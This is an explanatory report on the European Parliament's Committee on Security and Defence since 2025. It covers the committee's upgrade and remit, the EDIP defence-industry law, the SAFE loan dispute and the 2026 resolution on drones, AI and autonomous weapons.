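# The European Parliament's Committee on Security and Defence since 2025: defence industry law, drones and autonomous weapons

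## What is SEDE, and what power does it have?

The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) is one of the 22 standing committees of the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union. Its 43 members scrutinise the EU's common security and defence policy, under which member states run joint civilian and military missions abroad. Since January 2025 they have also helped write EU law on the arms industry. Parliament makes these laws with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and both work from proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive. All troops belong to the member states, which also provide most of the money for them.

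### From subcommittee to full committee

Parliament set up SEDE in 2004 as a subcommittee of its Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET), according to IEU Monitoring (2025). Under Rule 218 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, a subcommittee reports to its parent committee and draws its full members from it (European Parliament, 2024). *The extent of the European Parliament's competence in Common Security and Defence* (Moser and Blockmans, 2022), a study for SEDE, found that the rules described SEDE's job only vaguely, as assisting AFET.

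Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the case for making SEDE a full committee, but in July 2024, just after the European elections, Soler reported in *European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence unlikely to be promoted* that there was no majority for it. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew Europe group supported the change. Rasa Jukneviciene, an EPP member and former SEDE vice-chair, argued that if the Commission was to have a defence commissioner, Parliament needed a counterpart. The Socialists and Democrats thought the existing structure was "fit for purpose", but were open to an upgrade on certain conditions. Witold Waszczykowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) saw little that a full committee could do that a subcommittee couldn't, and objected to adding another layer of EU bureaucracy to defence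 planning. The Left rejected the idea outright.

By October the argument had moved on to timing and powers. Table.Media's *SEDE* (2024) gave 1 January as the new target date, because Parliament wanted to finish the hearings of the incoming Commission first. On 13 December the group leaders agreed on a package of full committees for defence and public health, plus temporary ones on housing and foreign interference (Soler and Iraola, 2024, *EU Parliament political groups strike deal on four new committees*). The EPP had pushed for the health committee. A Socialist was the likely chair for housing and a liberal for foreign interference. The package offered something to several groups, which probably explains where the missing majority came from better than any change of heart about defence does.

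The plenary, meaning the whole Parliament, approved the two standing committees on 18 December 2024 by 448 votes to 161, with 40 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI* shows that every voting member of the EPP and Renew was in favour, along with nearly all the Socialists and Greens. Opposition came from both ends of the chamber, with 38 of the 42 voting members of The Left against, as well as 68 of 76 from the right-wing Patriots for Europe and all 22 from Europe of Sovereign Nations. The ECR split, with 40 for, 12 against and 19 abstaining. Since one vote covered both defence and health, these figures are only a rough guide to support for a defence committee.

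The change took effect on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, the members elected Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann as chair by acclamation. She is a German liberal who had chaired the Bundestag's defence committee and was already chairing the subcommittee. Agence Europe's *Members of Committee on Security and Defence elect Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann as President* (2025) reported that her term would last two and a half years and that the existing vice-chairs also kept their posts.

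The leadership stayed the same, then, but the committee grew. Science|Business' *MEPs to form new committees on defence and health* (2024) reported a rise from 30 members to 43. (One Italian news report had the subcommittee at 43 already, but 30 is also the figure that Moser and Blockmans gave in 2022.)

### What the upgrade changed

Standing committees, unlike subcommittees, can draft, amend and vote on legislative proposals, according to Bortoletto (2024) in *Two new committees and two intergroups are born in the European Parliament*. Bortoletto says the same of own-initiative reports, which a committee writes without a legislative proposal before it, but that is too strong. Moser and Blockmans counted six own-initiative reports from SEDE between the 2019 elections and the spring of 2022, when it was still a subcommittee, including its annual reports on the common security and defence policy.

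The subcommittee did not have charge of legislation. The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) handled the regulation for the European Defence Fund, which has paid for joint defence research and development since 2021. AFET and the committees for the internal market and the budget gave formal opinions, while SEDE contributed only as a subcommittee.

A committee in charge of a law appoints the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and then leads its team in negotiations with the Council. According to Mańko (2024), *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*, the committee's chair or a vice-chair normally presides over that team. If a proposal affects the EU budget, the Committee on Budgets may assess whether the funding is sufficient and fits the EU's long-term budget, and the committee in charge may not amend those aspects itself.

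### The dispute over its remit

The European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024), the decision that created the committee, lists fifteen areas of responsibility, including defence research and joint production, hybrid threats such as cyberattacks, relations with NATO, and arms control and disarmament. SEDE also oversees several EU bodies, among them the European Defence Agency, which helps member states develop military capabilities together. This oversight can be quite informal. In February 2025, for example, 24 members visited the Agency to meet its operational directorates, according to the Agency's *European Parliament’s SEDE committee visits EDA* (2025).

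Many of the items come with a restriction. SEDE handles industrial cooperation only where it is aimed at "exclusively military use". Transport links with both civilian and military uses stay with the transport committee, which SEDE may advise. AFET keeps foreign policy as a whole, and SEDE must cooperate with it. The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to drones and artificial intelligence, since the same airframe or image-recognition software may be sold to both farmers and armies. Science|Business noted a similar uncertainty about research funding, since the new committee would clearly have a say on the European Defence Fund but much less clearly on the EU's general research programme, where the Commission was considering projects with military potential.

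Strack-Zimmermann said after the December vote that there had been talks about giving SEDE some of ITRE's responsibility for procurement and some of the transport committee's responsibility for military mobility. The matter was still unresolved when the new committee first met. Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025) reported that ITRE and AFET wanted to keep the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), then the most important defence bill before Parliament, and that AFET and SEDE disagreed about who should contribute to the Commission's upcoming White Paper on defence.

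Parliament's President assigns each proposal to a committee, and another committee or a political group has two weeks to challenge the choice. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the group leaders, then settles the dispute. If a subject belongs to two or three committees and none has the strongest claim, they can handle it jointly. Each appoints a rapporteur, the chairs take turns presiding, and all the members vote together as a single committee.

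SEDE handled its first large law, EDIP, jointly with ITRE. This gave SEDE more say than it had on the Defence Fund, but as the smaller committee it can lose a joint vote even if its own members agree. The committee result in the European Parliament's *MEPs push for a more ambitious European defence industry programme* totals 124 votes, and SEDE's 43 seats can account for little more than a third of them.

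### What the treaties allow

Parliament could not have given SEDE power over defence policy itself, because the EU's treaties reserve that power for governments. Under Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU cannot adopt legislative acts in foreign and security policy, and governments decide on the common security and defence policy unanimously. Moser and Blockmans point out that the treaty's section on that policy does not mention Parliament.

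Parliament's rights come mainly from Article 36. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, must regularly consult Parliament on the "main aspects and the basic choices" of foreign and defence policy, keep it informed, and ensure that its views are "duly taken into consideration". Parliament may ask questions and make recommendations, and it debates progress twice a year. The article does not specify how often "regularly" is, what form consultation takes, or what counts as due consideration.

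Parliament's access to classified information is also limited. Under a 2002 agreement, the chair of SEDE may ask the Council for information, but only a small group of members may see sensitive documents, on premises the Council chooses. The agreement does not cover documents with the lowest classification, which make up most of the classified documents in the Council's register. Moser and Blockmans argue that the EU's democratic principles rule out reading Parliament's role so narrowly that its scrutiny becomes meaningless. Their argument supports giving Parliament better information and consulting it properly, but it would not give Parliament a veto over a mission or a weapon.

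Parliament has some indirect leverage. It decides the EU budget jointly with the Council, including the part that pays for civilian defence-policy activities, and it can dismiss the Commission as a whole.

Industry is different because the rules for the EU's internal market and industrial policy are in a second treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which Parliament and the Council usually legislate as equals. Parliament has used that power to legislate on the Defence Fund, on export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, and in two 2009 directives, one on defence procurement and one on transfers of military products between member states.

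EDIP has the same kind of legal basis. The European Parliament's *European Defence Industry Programme and framework of measures* (2025) cites treaty articles on the internal market, industry, cooperation with non-EU countries and financial rules, but none on defence policy. This is why SEDE's binding work concerns factories and procurement. Strack-Zimmermann made the same distinction in December 2024, telling reporters that heads of government and defence ministers make the decisions, while on procurement and research "we can work together".

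Even here, Article 122 of the same treaty lets the Council bypass Parliament and adopt certain economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, for instance when supplies of important products run short. Since 2024, Parliament's rules have provided for the Commission's president to explain the choice of that article to Parliament, and for the legal affairs committee to check it. Neither step gives Parliament a vote on the measure.

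### Laws, reports and resolutions

Three kinds of text come out of this system, and they can look much alike on the page.

A law starts with a Commission proposal. The committee in charge votes on amendments to the proposal, Parliament's team negotiates with the Council, and the plenary votes on the result. Once the Council has adopted the same text, the law binds governments, companies and the Commission. Parliament records its vote in a "legislative resolution". The name is confusing because Parliament's other resolutions have no legal force.

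A committee that wants to write an own-initiative report first needs authorisation from the Conference of Presidents (European Parliament, 2025, Rule 55). The committee then drafts the report, amends it and votes on it before sending it to the plenary. For most such reports, only the rapporteur, to take account of new information, or at least a tenth of all members can propose amendments in plenary, though political groups may table a complete alternative. This gives the committee strong influence over the wording. Once adopted, the report is Parliament's official opinion, but the Commission and the Council are not bound to follow it. Parliament's drones resolution of January 2026 began in SEDE as an own-initiative report.

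The remaining kind needs no committee report. When the Commission or the Council makes a statement in plenary, Parliament may close the debate with a resolution. Under Rule 136 of the rules of the European Parliament (2025), a political group, a committee or a sufficient number of members can table a draft, and groups that agree can replace their separate drafts with a joint one. Parliament then votes at the earliest opportunity. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the white paper* took this route, so Parliament could say what it wanted from the White Paper without a report from AFET or SEDE.

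Such a resolution, like an own-initiative report, has no legal force. Moser and Blockmans write that Parliament's non-binding texts have some power to put subjects on other institutions' agendas, but they warn against mistaking this for law-making.

### Drones and degrees of autonomy

SEDE deals with weapons programmes and arms control, and drones fall under both. A drone, in the broad sense, is an uncrewed air, land or sea vehicle controlled by a remote operator or its own software. Counter-drone systems detect, jam or destroy hostile drones.

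How much the software does varies a great deal. Take a small flying drone that carries an explosive charge towards a military truck:

- **Remote piloting:** a soldier watches the video feed and steers the drone all the way to the truck.
- **Automatic guidance:** the soldier picks out the truck on a screen, and the software flies the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has still chosen this truck.
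- **Selection by software:** the soldier sends the drone to an area with a general description of what to attack. The software finds a truck that fits and strikes it, and no person has decided on that particular attack.

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack people without a human deciding on the particular attack. The last of these drones meets that definition if it can strike a truck with people inside. Parliament's earlier calls for a ban were about such weapons. A drone that has only automatic guidance does not meet the definition, although it may fly its final seconds without contact with anyone.

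Suppose instead that the software finds the truck and then waits for a soldier's approval. There is now a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the attack before it happens. Meaningful human control is a stricter but vaguer standard. It requires people to keep real control over the choice of targets and the use of lethal force, but there is no single agreed definition of "real". A soldier who has three seconds to approve a strike based on one blurred image is in the loop, but it is hard to call that meaningful control.

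## What did SEDE and Parliament obtain from the White Paper, ReArm Europe and EDIP?

How much Parliament could obtain from the EU's rearmament plans in 2025 depended mostly on their legal form. It could only give advice on the White Paper, and it had no vote on SAFE, the €150 billion loan scheme at the centre of ReArm Europe. It negotiated with the Council as an equal on EDIP, which is a hundredth the size of SAFE, and SEDE helped lead the talks.

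### The resolution of March 2025

Parliament adopted its resolution on 12 March 2025, a week before the White Paper came out, by 419 votes to 204, with 46 abstentions. The EPP, Socialists and Democrats, ECR, Renew and Greens groups tabled the text, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the white paper on the future of European defence* (2025). It was not a SEDE report, although SEDE's members may well have worked on their groups' drafts.

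Parliament's most specific requests were on drones. In its *White paper on the future of European defence* (2025), it asked the Commission for an EU drones package. The package would include money for research on drones and counter-drone systems, an industrial programme to jointly develop, produce and buy them, and a regulation on civilian and military drone use. Parliament wanted Ukrainian companies to take part and "frontline states" to develop drone technology as well, since those countries know best what their armies need.

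The resolution mentions AI only in lists. It suggests AI, along with missiles, air transport and drones, as a field for joint projects that no single country could afford, and includes it among the technological challenges for a better-funded successor to the European Defence Fund. Members also wanted a European research agency modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with its own venture capital. The resolution does not mention lethal autonomous weapons.

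Parliament welcomed the ReArm Europe funding plan, which the Commission's president had proposed on 4 March. It also wanted more oversight powers, including a representative on the Defence Industrial Readiness Board, which the Commission had proposed as part of EDIP without a place for Parliament.

### How close the White Paper came

The European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025), which the High Representative co-signed, lists seven priority areas: air and missile defence; artillery; ammunition and missiles; drones and counter-drone systems; military mobility; AI, quantum computing, cyber and electronic warfare; and a group that includes air transport, surveillance and the protection of infrastructure.

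The seven areas include drones and AI, but this is weak evidence that Parliament had any influence. Its vote is better evidence that a majority supported the plan than that Parliament helped write it. The Commission took the seven areas from gaps that member states had already identified, and national leaders had named their priority capabilities at a summit on 6 March, six days before Parliament voted.

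The White Paper is also less specific about drones than the resolution. Its entry for that priority describes the technology but proposes neither the package nor the regulation. The chapter on Ukraine comes closer to what Parliament wanted because it includes support for Ukrainian drone production and joint ventures between European and Ukrainian firms.

The White Paper went further on autonomy than Parliament had. It defined drones to include vehicles that "operate autonomously using advanced software and sensors". In a later chapter, the European Commission predicted that autonomous ground vehicles would take the lead in early combat operations, and it saw "ample opportunity for Europe to excel in robot weapons" and the software to run them. It warned that rivals were investing heavily and that Europe had little time to catch up. The passage did not mention human control over what such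 weapons attack. The Commission also promised a technology roadmap for arms, starting with AI and quantum computing.

### ReArm Europe and the money behind it

ReArm Europe is the financial side of the White Paper. It has five parts:

- SAFE, with up to €150 billion in loans to member states.
- Looser EU limits on national budgets, so that governments can spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP on defence for four years.
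- More freedom to use existing EU funds for defence, including regional development money.
- More investment from the European Investment Bank, which planned to double its yearly funding for security and defence projects to €2 billion.
- Measures to attract private capital.

The Commission estimated that all this could bring defence investment to at least €800 billion over four years. That figure is a projection, not an EU budget. SAFE loans make up €150 billion of it, and most of the rest depends on whether governments use the looser limits.

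Parliament did legislate on the part about existing EU funds. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) changed five earlier laws to encourage defence investment from the EU budget. SEDE seems to have played a small role. In what appears to be the same file, the European Parliament (2025) worked from an ITRE report, and SEDE gave only an opinion.

### SAFE and the court case

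Under SAFE, the Commission borrows on the capital markets and lends to the governments that apply. The guarantee is the "headroom" in the EU budget, which the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* explains as the gap between the ceilings on the EU's revenue and its payments. A member state with a SAFE loan must buy together with at least one other country, which can be another member state, Ukraine, or a non-EU member of the European Economic Area such as Norway. The White Paper foresaw stricter conditions for complex systems like AI and air defence than for ammunition, an approach inspired by the discussions on EDIP, so Parliament's work on EDIP may have had some indirect effect on SAFE.

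It had no direct effect, because the Commission proposed SAFE under Article 122, the emergency article that leaves the decision to the Council. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs unanimously judged this the wrong legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, passed the objection on to the Commission and the Council. MNI's *EU Officials Ignore Legal Warning On Defence Loans* reported that senior finance officials agreed only to "take note" and "move on". The Council adopted SAFE on 27 May 2025.

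Eunews reported that the Legal Affairs Committee then voted 20 to none, with three abstentions, to recommend going to court. Parliament announced the case on 20 August. Its two largest groups both complained about the procedure. René Repasi, a German Socialist, told Agence Europe that the Commission treated Parliament "less as a democratic partner and more as a hurdle". Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues (2025), nearly all from the EPP, raised the case in a written question.

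Parliament mainly argues that SAFE is defence industrial policy and so belongs under Article 173, which is one of EDIP's legal bases and would have given Parliament an equal say. It also argues that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of Article 122. The Council's lawyers summarised both arguments in the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025).

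The Commission cited urgency as its justification, and the timelines partly support this. SAFE was adopted about ten weeks after the White Paper, while EDIP took 21 months from proposal to adoption under the ordinary legislative procedure. But governments also contributed to that delay. They had not yet agreed their position on EDIP when Parliament agreed its own, within six weeks of declaring the file urgent. SAFE also runs until 2030, which is a long time for an emergency measure.

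According to an analysis from PubAffairs Bruxelles, SAFE falls somewhere between emergency solidarity and ordinary industrial policy, and the Court will probably uphold it. The analysis also warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional lawyers, traces this trend back to the pandemic and the energy crisis. The case still seemed to be open in April 2026, when Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, discussed it.

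The case does not suspend SAFE. In October 2026 the Commission approved Hungary's application for €5.4 billion, which completed the first round and left just over €21 billion for a second, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). Because nearly €129 billion has already been allocated, a win for Parliament would probably matter more for the next emergency scheme than for this one.

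### How SEDE and ITRE negotiated EDIP

The Commission proposed EDIP on 5 March 2024 to follow two emergency laws from 2023, one for ammunition production and one for joint procurement, which both expired in 2025. EDIP pays grants for similar purposes but covers a wider range of equipment over a longer period.

On 13 March 2025, the day after the White Paper resolution, Parliament put EDIP under its urgency procedure at the EPP's request. Agence Europe's *European Parliament activates urgency procedure for European Defence Industry Programme* (2025) identified the two rapporteurs, both French, as the Socialist Raphaël Glucksmann for SEDE and the EPP's François-Xavier Bellamy for ITRE.

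The committees voted together on 24 April. They adopted the text by 70 votes to 46, with 8 abstentions, and then voted by 90 to 20, with 5 abstentions, to open negotiations with the Council. At least 20 of the members who voted for negotiations had not voted for the text.

Negotiations dragged on because the institutions disagreed over how far to involve companies and other actors from outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *2025 in review*. The institutions reached a deal on 16 October. Four days later the two committees approved it by 94 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions, a much wider margin than in April (Agence Europe's *MEPs approve interinstitutional agreement on EDIP programme* (2025)).

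The plenary then approved the agreement on 25 November by 457 votes to 148, with 33 abstentions. Gessant's *European Parliament lends its support to provisionnal agreement on EDIP* reported that The Left had tabled an amendment to reject the whole proposal. It failed by 116 votes to 490, with most of its support coming from The Left and the two groups furthest to the right. The Council approved the law on 8 December. It appeared in the Official Journal on 29 December, as Garrigues' *The EU adopts a comprehensive legal framework to strengthen the defense industry* (2026) records, and took effect the next day.

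### What Parliament won and lost

Parliament's negotiating mandate was the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2025), which carries the number A10-0084/2025. The main differences between it and the law are these:

| | Parliament's mandate, April 2025 | Final law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core budget, 2025 to 2027 | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Extra money | At least €15 billion from member states | Voluntary contributions |
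| Support for Ukraine's arms industry | At least €5 billion in extra contributions from member states | €300 million out of the €1.5 billion |
| Origin of components | EU and associated countries: at least 70% of the product's estimated value | Other countries: at most 35% of the estimated cost of components |

Parliament clearly lost on money. The rapporteurs' first draft asked for €21.5 billion, including €15 billion from SAFE, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s co-rapporteurs want to increase funds available under EDIP*. (The headline gives a twentyfold increase, but the figures in the article give about fourteenfold.) The negotiators ended up with €1.5 billion, the sum the Commission had originally proposed. Ferguson and Sochacka (2025), of Parliament's research service, described this more favourably in *Plenary round-up*, writing that the negotiators had "succeeded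 in maintaining" that amount.

Several members complained in the November debate that this was too little. Spread over three years, it comes to €500 million a year, or about 0.15% of the €326 billion that member states spent on defence in 2024. One reply was that other money could top it up, such as contributions linked to SAFE and unspent money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The three institutions also agreed that payments by non-EU countries to take part in SAFE should go to EDIP. They set a target of at least €150 million for a fund for smaller defence companies, as recorded in the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution*. These are statements of intent and do not require anyone to contribute.

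Hannah Neumann, who negotiated for the Greens in SEDE, accepted the deal but conceded that the budget "remains limited". In *Europe’s first ever defence industry programme*, she counted the secured funding for Ukraine as real progress. Parliament had complained in March 2025 that the Ukraine instrument had no budget, so this was a gain. But the €300 million for Ukraine came out of the same €1.5 billion, which left €1.2 billion for everything else.

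### The limit on foreign components

Parliament did better on "buy European", the principle that EDIP should fund mainly European products. Under the final rule, components from outside the EU and associated countries may make up at most 35% of the estimated cost of a product's components. Associated countries are non-EU countries in the programme, such as Norway.

To qualify for EDIP money, a drone with €10,000 worth of components may contain up to €3,500 worth from non-associated countries. If 60%, or €6,000 worth, came from those countries, the manufacturer would have to replace €2,500 worth with European or associated-country parts. Parliament's drones resolution of January 2026 gives a 60% figure for dependence on foreign drone parts, but does not state that this is a share of cost, so the figure cannot be used to work out how far a real drone is from the limit.

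The drop from Parliament's 70% to the law's 65% is a bigger concession than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things. Parliament wanted European components to make up 70% of the finished product's value, which also includes assembly and profit. If the same drone were worth €12,000, it would need €8,400 of European components, leaving room for only €1,600 of foreign parts, less than half of what the law allows. The mandate left the exact calculation to the Commission, however, which might have softened the requirement in practice.

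A limit on cost also doesn't account for how important a part is. A cheap foreign chip may be harder to replace than an expensive airframe. Parliament's mandate addressed this by requiring that no non-associated country be able to restrict a product's use, and that the company with authority over its design be eligible for EDIP funding. An army could then modify its drones without asking permission from abroad. The final deal excludes suppliers that pose a risk to EU security, an exclusion that Ferguson and Sochacka call a key priority for Parliament.

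Governments disagreed about European preference. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament backs defence industry support package* pointed out that many of them have traditionally bought from the United States. Grosswald's *EDIP*, a newsletter article, describes France as the strongest advocate of the rule and Poland as its strongest opponent. The best argument against it is in the White Paper, where the Commission admitted that European industry could not make weapons in the quantities or at the speed member states need. A country that expects an attack may therefore not want to wait for a European supplier.

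Bellamy argued in the EPP Group's *EDIP* (2025) that European weapons guarantee "full autonomy of action" after decades of dangerous dependence. Parliament's March resolution had been more careful, calling European preference a guiding principle but not one to pursue at the expense of readiness. The preference rule applies only to products that EDIP helps to fund. Poland can still buy whatever it likes with its own money, and EDIP's budget is so small that most purchases will fall outside the rule.

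### Joint projects and security of supply

EDIP also creates European Defence Projects of Common Interest, the large joint projects that Parliament had welcomed in March. In its mandate, Parliament wanted each project to involve at least six member states, or four if they were highly exposed to a military threat. It left it to the Council to choose the projects, on a proposal from the Commission, because they affect national security. But it asked for a say in how EDIP would fund them, through a procedure that gives Parliament the same documents as national experts.

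The Commission has so far identified four such projects, according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an Italian think tank. One is the European Drone Defence Initiative, which comes closest to the joint drone programme Parliament had requested. The others are the Eastern Flank Watch, an air shield and a space shield. SEDE made its own recommendations on flagship projects in January 2026 and included AI among the gaps.

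Parliament had been asking since 2022 for an EU-wide security-of-supply system to deal with shortages, arguing that one missing raw material or component can stop a whole production line. Under its mandate, the EU would map the supply chains for important defence products. National authorities would alert the Defence Industrial Readiness Board if they learned of a serious risk of disruption, so that governments could respond together. According to EUbusiness, the final law contains the first such framework at EU level.

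Applications for the first EDIP money have been open since 31 March 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission adopts €1.5 billion EDIP programme to boost defence industry*. The Commission set aside €240 million for joint procurement, including of counter-drone systems; €100 million for investment in defence start-ups and other smaller companies; and €35.3 million for innovation by European and Ukrainian firms.

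## What did the 2026 drones resolution ask for?

Parliament's March 2025 resolution on the White Paper was most specific about drones. SEDE then wrote a report on them, which became the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026). This resolution asks for combat drone units throughout Europe's armies, cheaper ways to shoot drones down, faster purchasing and close cooperation with Ukraine. It treats AI mainly as a capability that Europe needs. It has 327 paragraphs and is not legally binding. The Commission replied in May 2026 but did not respond to the requests about combat units or AI.

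### The report and the votes

The rapporteur was Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the ECR. He drew on the experience of front-line drone operators and on visits to research and production sites, according to the ECR Group's *Europe must accelerate drone and counter-drone production to restore deterrence*. SEDE considered his draft on 13 October 2025 (European Parliament, 2025, minutes). The committee adopted the report on 3 December by 31 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions (Marinescu, 2026, *EU under drone pressure*).

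Pozņaks argued in the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare* that anyone who still saw drones as optional "has not understood what is happening on the battlefield". Ferguson and Sochacka say the aim was to shift from a mainly regulatory approach to one focused on operational capabilities.

The plenary adopted the report on 22 January 2026 by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare* gives the split by group:

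| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 102 | 1 | 8 |
| Patriots for Europe | 37 | 15 | 24 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 62 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew Europe | 63 | 0 | 1 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 1 | 13 |
| The Left | 2 | 34 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Non-attached members | 7 | 15 | 5 |

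The Left cast half of the votes against. Opposition was much smaller than in March 2025, when 204 members voted against the White Paper resolution. Drones also seem to have been easier to agree on than general defence policy. Czech members backed the drones report by 14 votes to 2, but a day earlier they had voted 11 to 6 against SEDE's annual report on the common security and defence policy, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*.

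Pozņaks said after the vote that the report had "close to 90% political support". That is true only if one excludes abstentions. Of all the members who voted, 77% were in favour.

### Lessons from Ukraine

According to the resolution, drones have caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. It gives no percentage or source for this claim, and it cites no sources for its other figures on drone warfare.

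The resolution puts Ukraine's production at more than 4.5 million drones a year, or over 12,000 a day. Marinescu describes the same number as capacity, which may be higher than actual production, since the resolution also states that a lack of investment limits Ukraine's output. Russia supposedly makes "several million" a year, more than the United States and Europe combined. That comparison probably excludes Ukraine, because otherwise Russia would have to make well over 4.5 million.

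The resolution also states that Russia and China work in innovation cycles of three to six months. It warns that European testing, certification and purchasing take so long that equipment may be obsolete by the time armies deploy it. The risk of obsolescence probably also explains why Parliament wants to stockpile components rather than complete drones.

Much of the innovation is about jamming, as both sides try to cut the radio link between drone and pilot or disrupt satellite navigation. The resolution recommends jam-resistant antennas and a protected signal from the EU's Galileo satellites. It also stresses the importance of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to jam. Another way to counter jamming is software that lets the drone continue on its own, which is one reason armies are interested in AI.

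The resolution calls the cost of intercepting drones "unsustainably high" but gives no prices. Marinescu mentions interceptors and missiles that cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of euros. An army that fired a €500,000 missile at a €5,000 drone would spend a hundred times as much as the attacker, who could keep sending drones until the missiles ran out. The missile would still be good value if it saved a target as valuable as a power station, provided that enough missiles were left for the next attack.

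### Dependence on Chinese and American parts

The resolution states that 60% of drone components come from the United States and China. It doesn't specify which drones, though Marinescu takes it to mean those used in the EU. The figure combines the United States, an ally, with China, which the resolution accuses of increasing its deliveries to Russia.

The figures for China alone are more useful:

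- DJI, a Chinese company, has an estimated 74% of the commercial drone market.
- China makes nine out of ten of the sensors or optical systems needed to identify and strike targets.
- China controls 85% of the world's lithium battery capacity and 98% of rare-earth refining.

Market share in commercial drones is weak evidence about what armies buy, but the other two figures directly concern weapons. On 9 October 2025, China announced export controls on products containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Exporters would need a licence, and foreign defence companies would not get one. The resolution describes these rules as partially implemented.

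Parliament wants manufacturers to bring production back to Europe and wants full European control over drone software. A "European Drone Sovereignty Index" would measure how much of each model depends on non-EU suppliers, so that funding could favour the models that depend on them least. Small firms could take scarce parts from EU stockpiles and replace them once their production had grown.

The resolution is unclear about how far this independence should go. One recital says European states should be "fully autonomous in defence matters", but a later paragraph encourages governments to integrate European industry with partners such as the United States where those partners offer critical capabilities or raw materials.

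### Combat units and air defence

The most ambitious military request is for combat drone units, both anti-tank and anti-personnel, in companies, battalions and brigades across the EU and NATO. A company is a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. The drone units would be a permanent part of these formations, so a company commander would not have to wait for drones from a higher headquarters. The resolution also recommends Ukraine's practice of letting platoons, which are smaller still, control drones. (Another paragraph recommends strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles", an ambiguous phrase.)

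Parliament asked the Commission and the High Representative for a two-year programme to equip, train and certify the units. It also wanted a six-month EU-NATO pilot with the first company-level units, followed by a public report on how they performed. But only national governments could create such units.

To make interception cheaper, Parliament asks for joint programmes on jamming, lasers, acoustic detection and AI-guided interception. It also wants more of the existing anti-aircraft systems, which it considers the most effective and cost-efficient defence in Ukraine so far. Infantry would get anti-drone rifles and interceptor drones, while tanks, ships and supply vehicles would get counter-drone equipment.

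The resolution supports the "drone wall" proposed by the Commission's president, a system that would combine detection, command and control, and affordable interception. It asks for a technical roadmap drawn up in close cooperation with Ukraine. The resolution's first paragraph also uses "drone wall" for something much smaller, the mix of sensors and lasers that soldiers would use to protect themselves on the battlefield.

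Parliament also wants governments to prepare for drones that get past defences by planning shelters and early warnings for civilians. It asks them to be ready to activate Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, the mutual assistance clause, if hostile acts amount to an armed attack.

### Faster purchasing and help from Ukraine

According to the resolution, small and medium-sized firms make up 80% of the European light-drone industry, but large established contractors dominate major procurement. Parliament therefore wants lists of pre-approved suppliers that new firms could join by passing an inspection, without a long record of past contracts. The European Defence Agency would have a separate track for buying off-the-shelf drones. In urgent cases, armies could try out drones that had not yet completed certification.

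Testing rules are another obstacle, since developers need to fly their drones over long distances, under jamming and on unusual radio frequencies. One proposal would drop "non-critical" security requirements in early trials so that new companies can take part. If officials define "non-critical" too broadly, this could expose drones to cyberattacks and espionage, to which the resolution warns they are particularly vulnerable.

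Parliament wants Ukraine to be a partner in all EU drone initiatives. Ukrainian experts would sit on governance boards, the European Defence Agency would open an office in Ukraine, and a shared database would collect battlefield lessons. Parliament also recommends the "Danish model", in which governments pay Ukrainian companies to make weapons for Ukraine's army. It wants frozen Russian assets to be used for Ukrainian drones. But it cautions against simply copying Ukrainian doctrine, because member states have different armed forces and face different conditions.

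### AI as a capability

The resolution has a four-paragraph section on AI and mentions AI in many of its other requests. Parliament's official summary, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, does not mention AI.

Parliament encourages governments to integrate "edge AI" and "swarm autonomy" into Europe's defence industry. Edge AI runs on the drone itself, so it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. In a swarm, many drones coordinate, which could let a few operators direct a large attack. Parliament also wants the European Defence Fund (EDF) to pay for multinational research on "AI autonomy", propulsion and jam-resistant control links.

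The resolution also calls for the EU Military Staff and the European Defence Agency to organise joint training with AI-enabled drones and support their procurement. Operators would practise swarm tactics and autonomous targeting on secure ranges and in simulations, and the Agency would get funding for the computing power needed to simulate swarms.

Much of this is modelled on Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack in which Ukraine struck Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks inside Russia. The resolution recalls that the technology enabled the drones to "autonomously identify and engage military targets". It encourages the EDF to keep supporting AI for the "autonomous operation and navigation of drones".

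The resolution names Spiderweb as the example, which blurs the distinction between drones flying to a target on their own and choosing one on their own. It doesn't explain how much the Spiderweb drones did without their operators.

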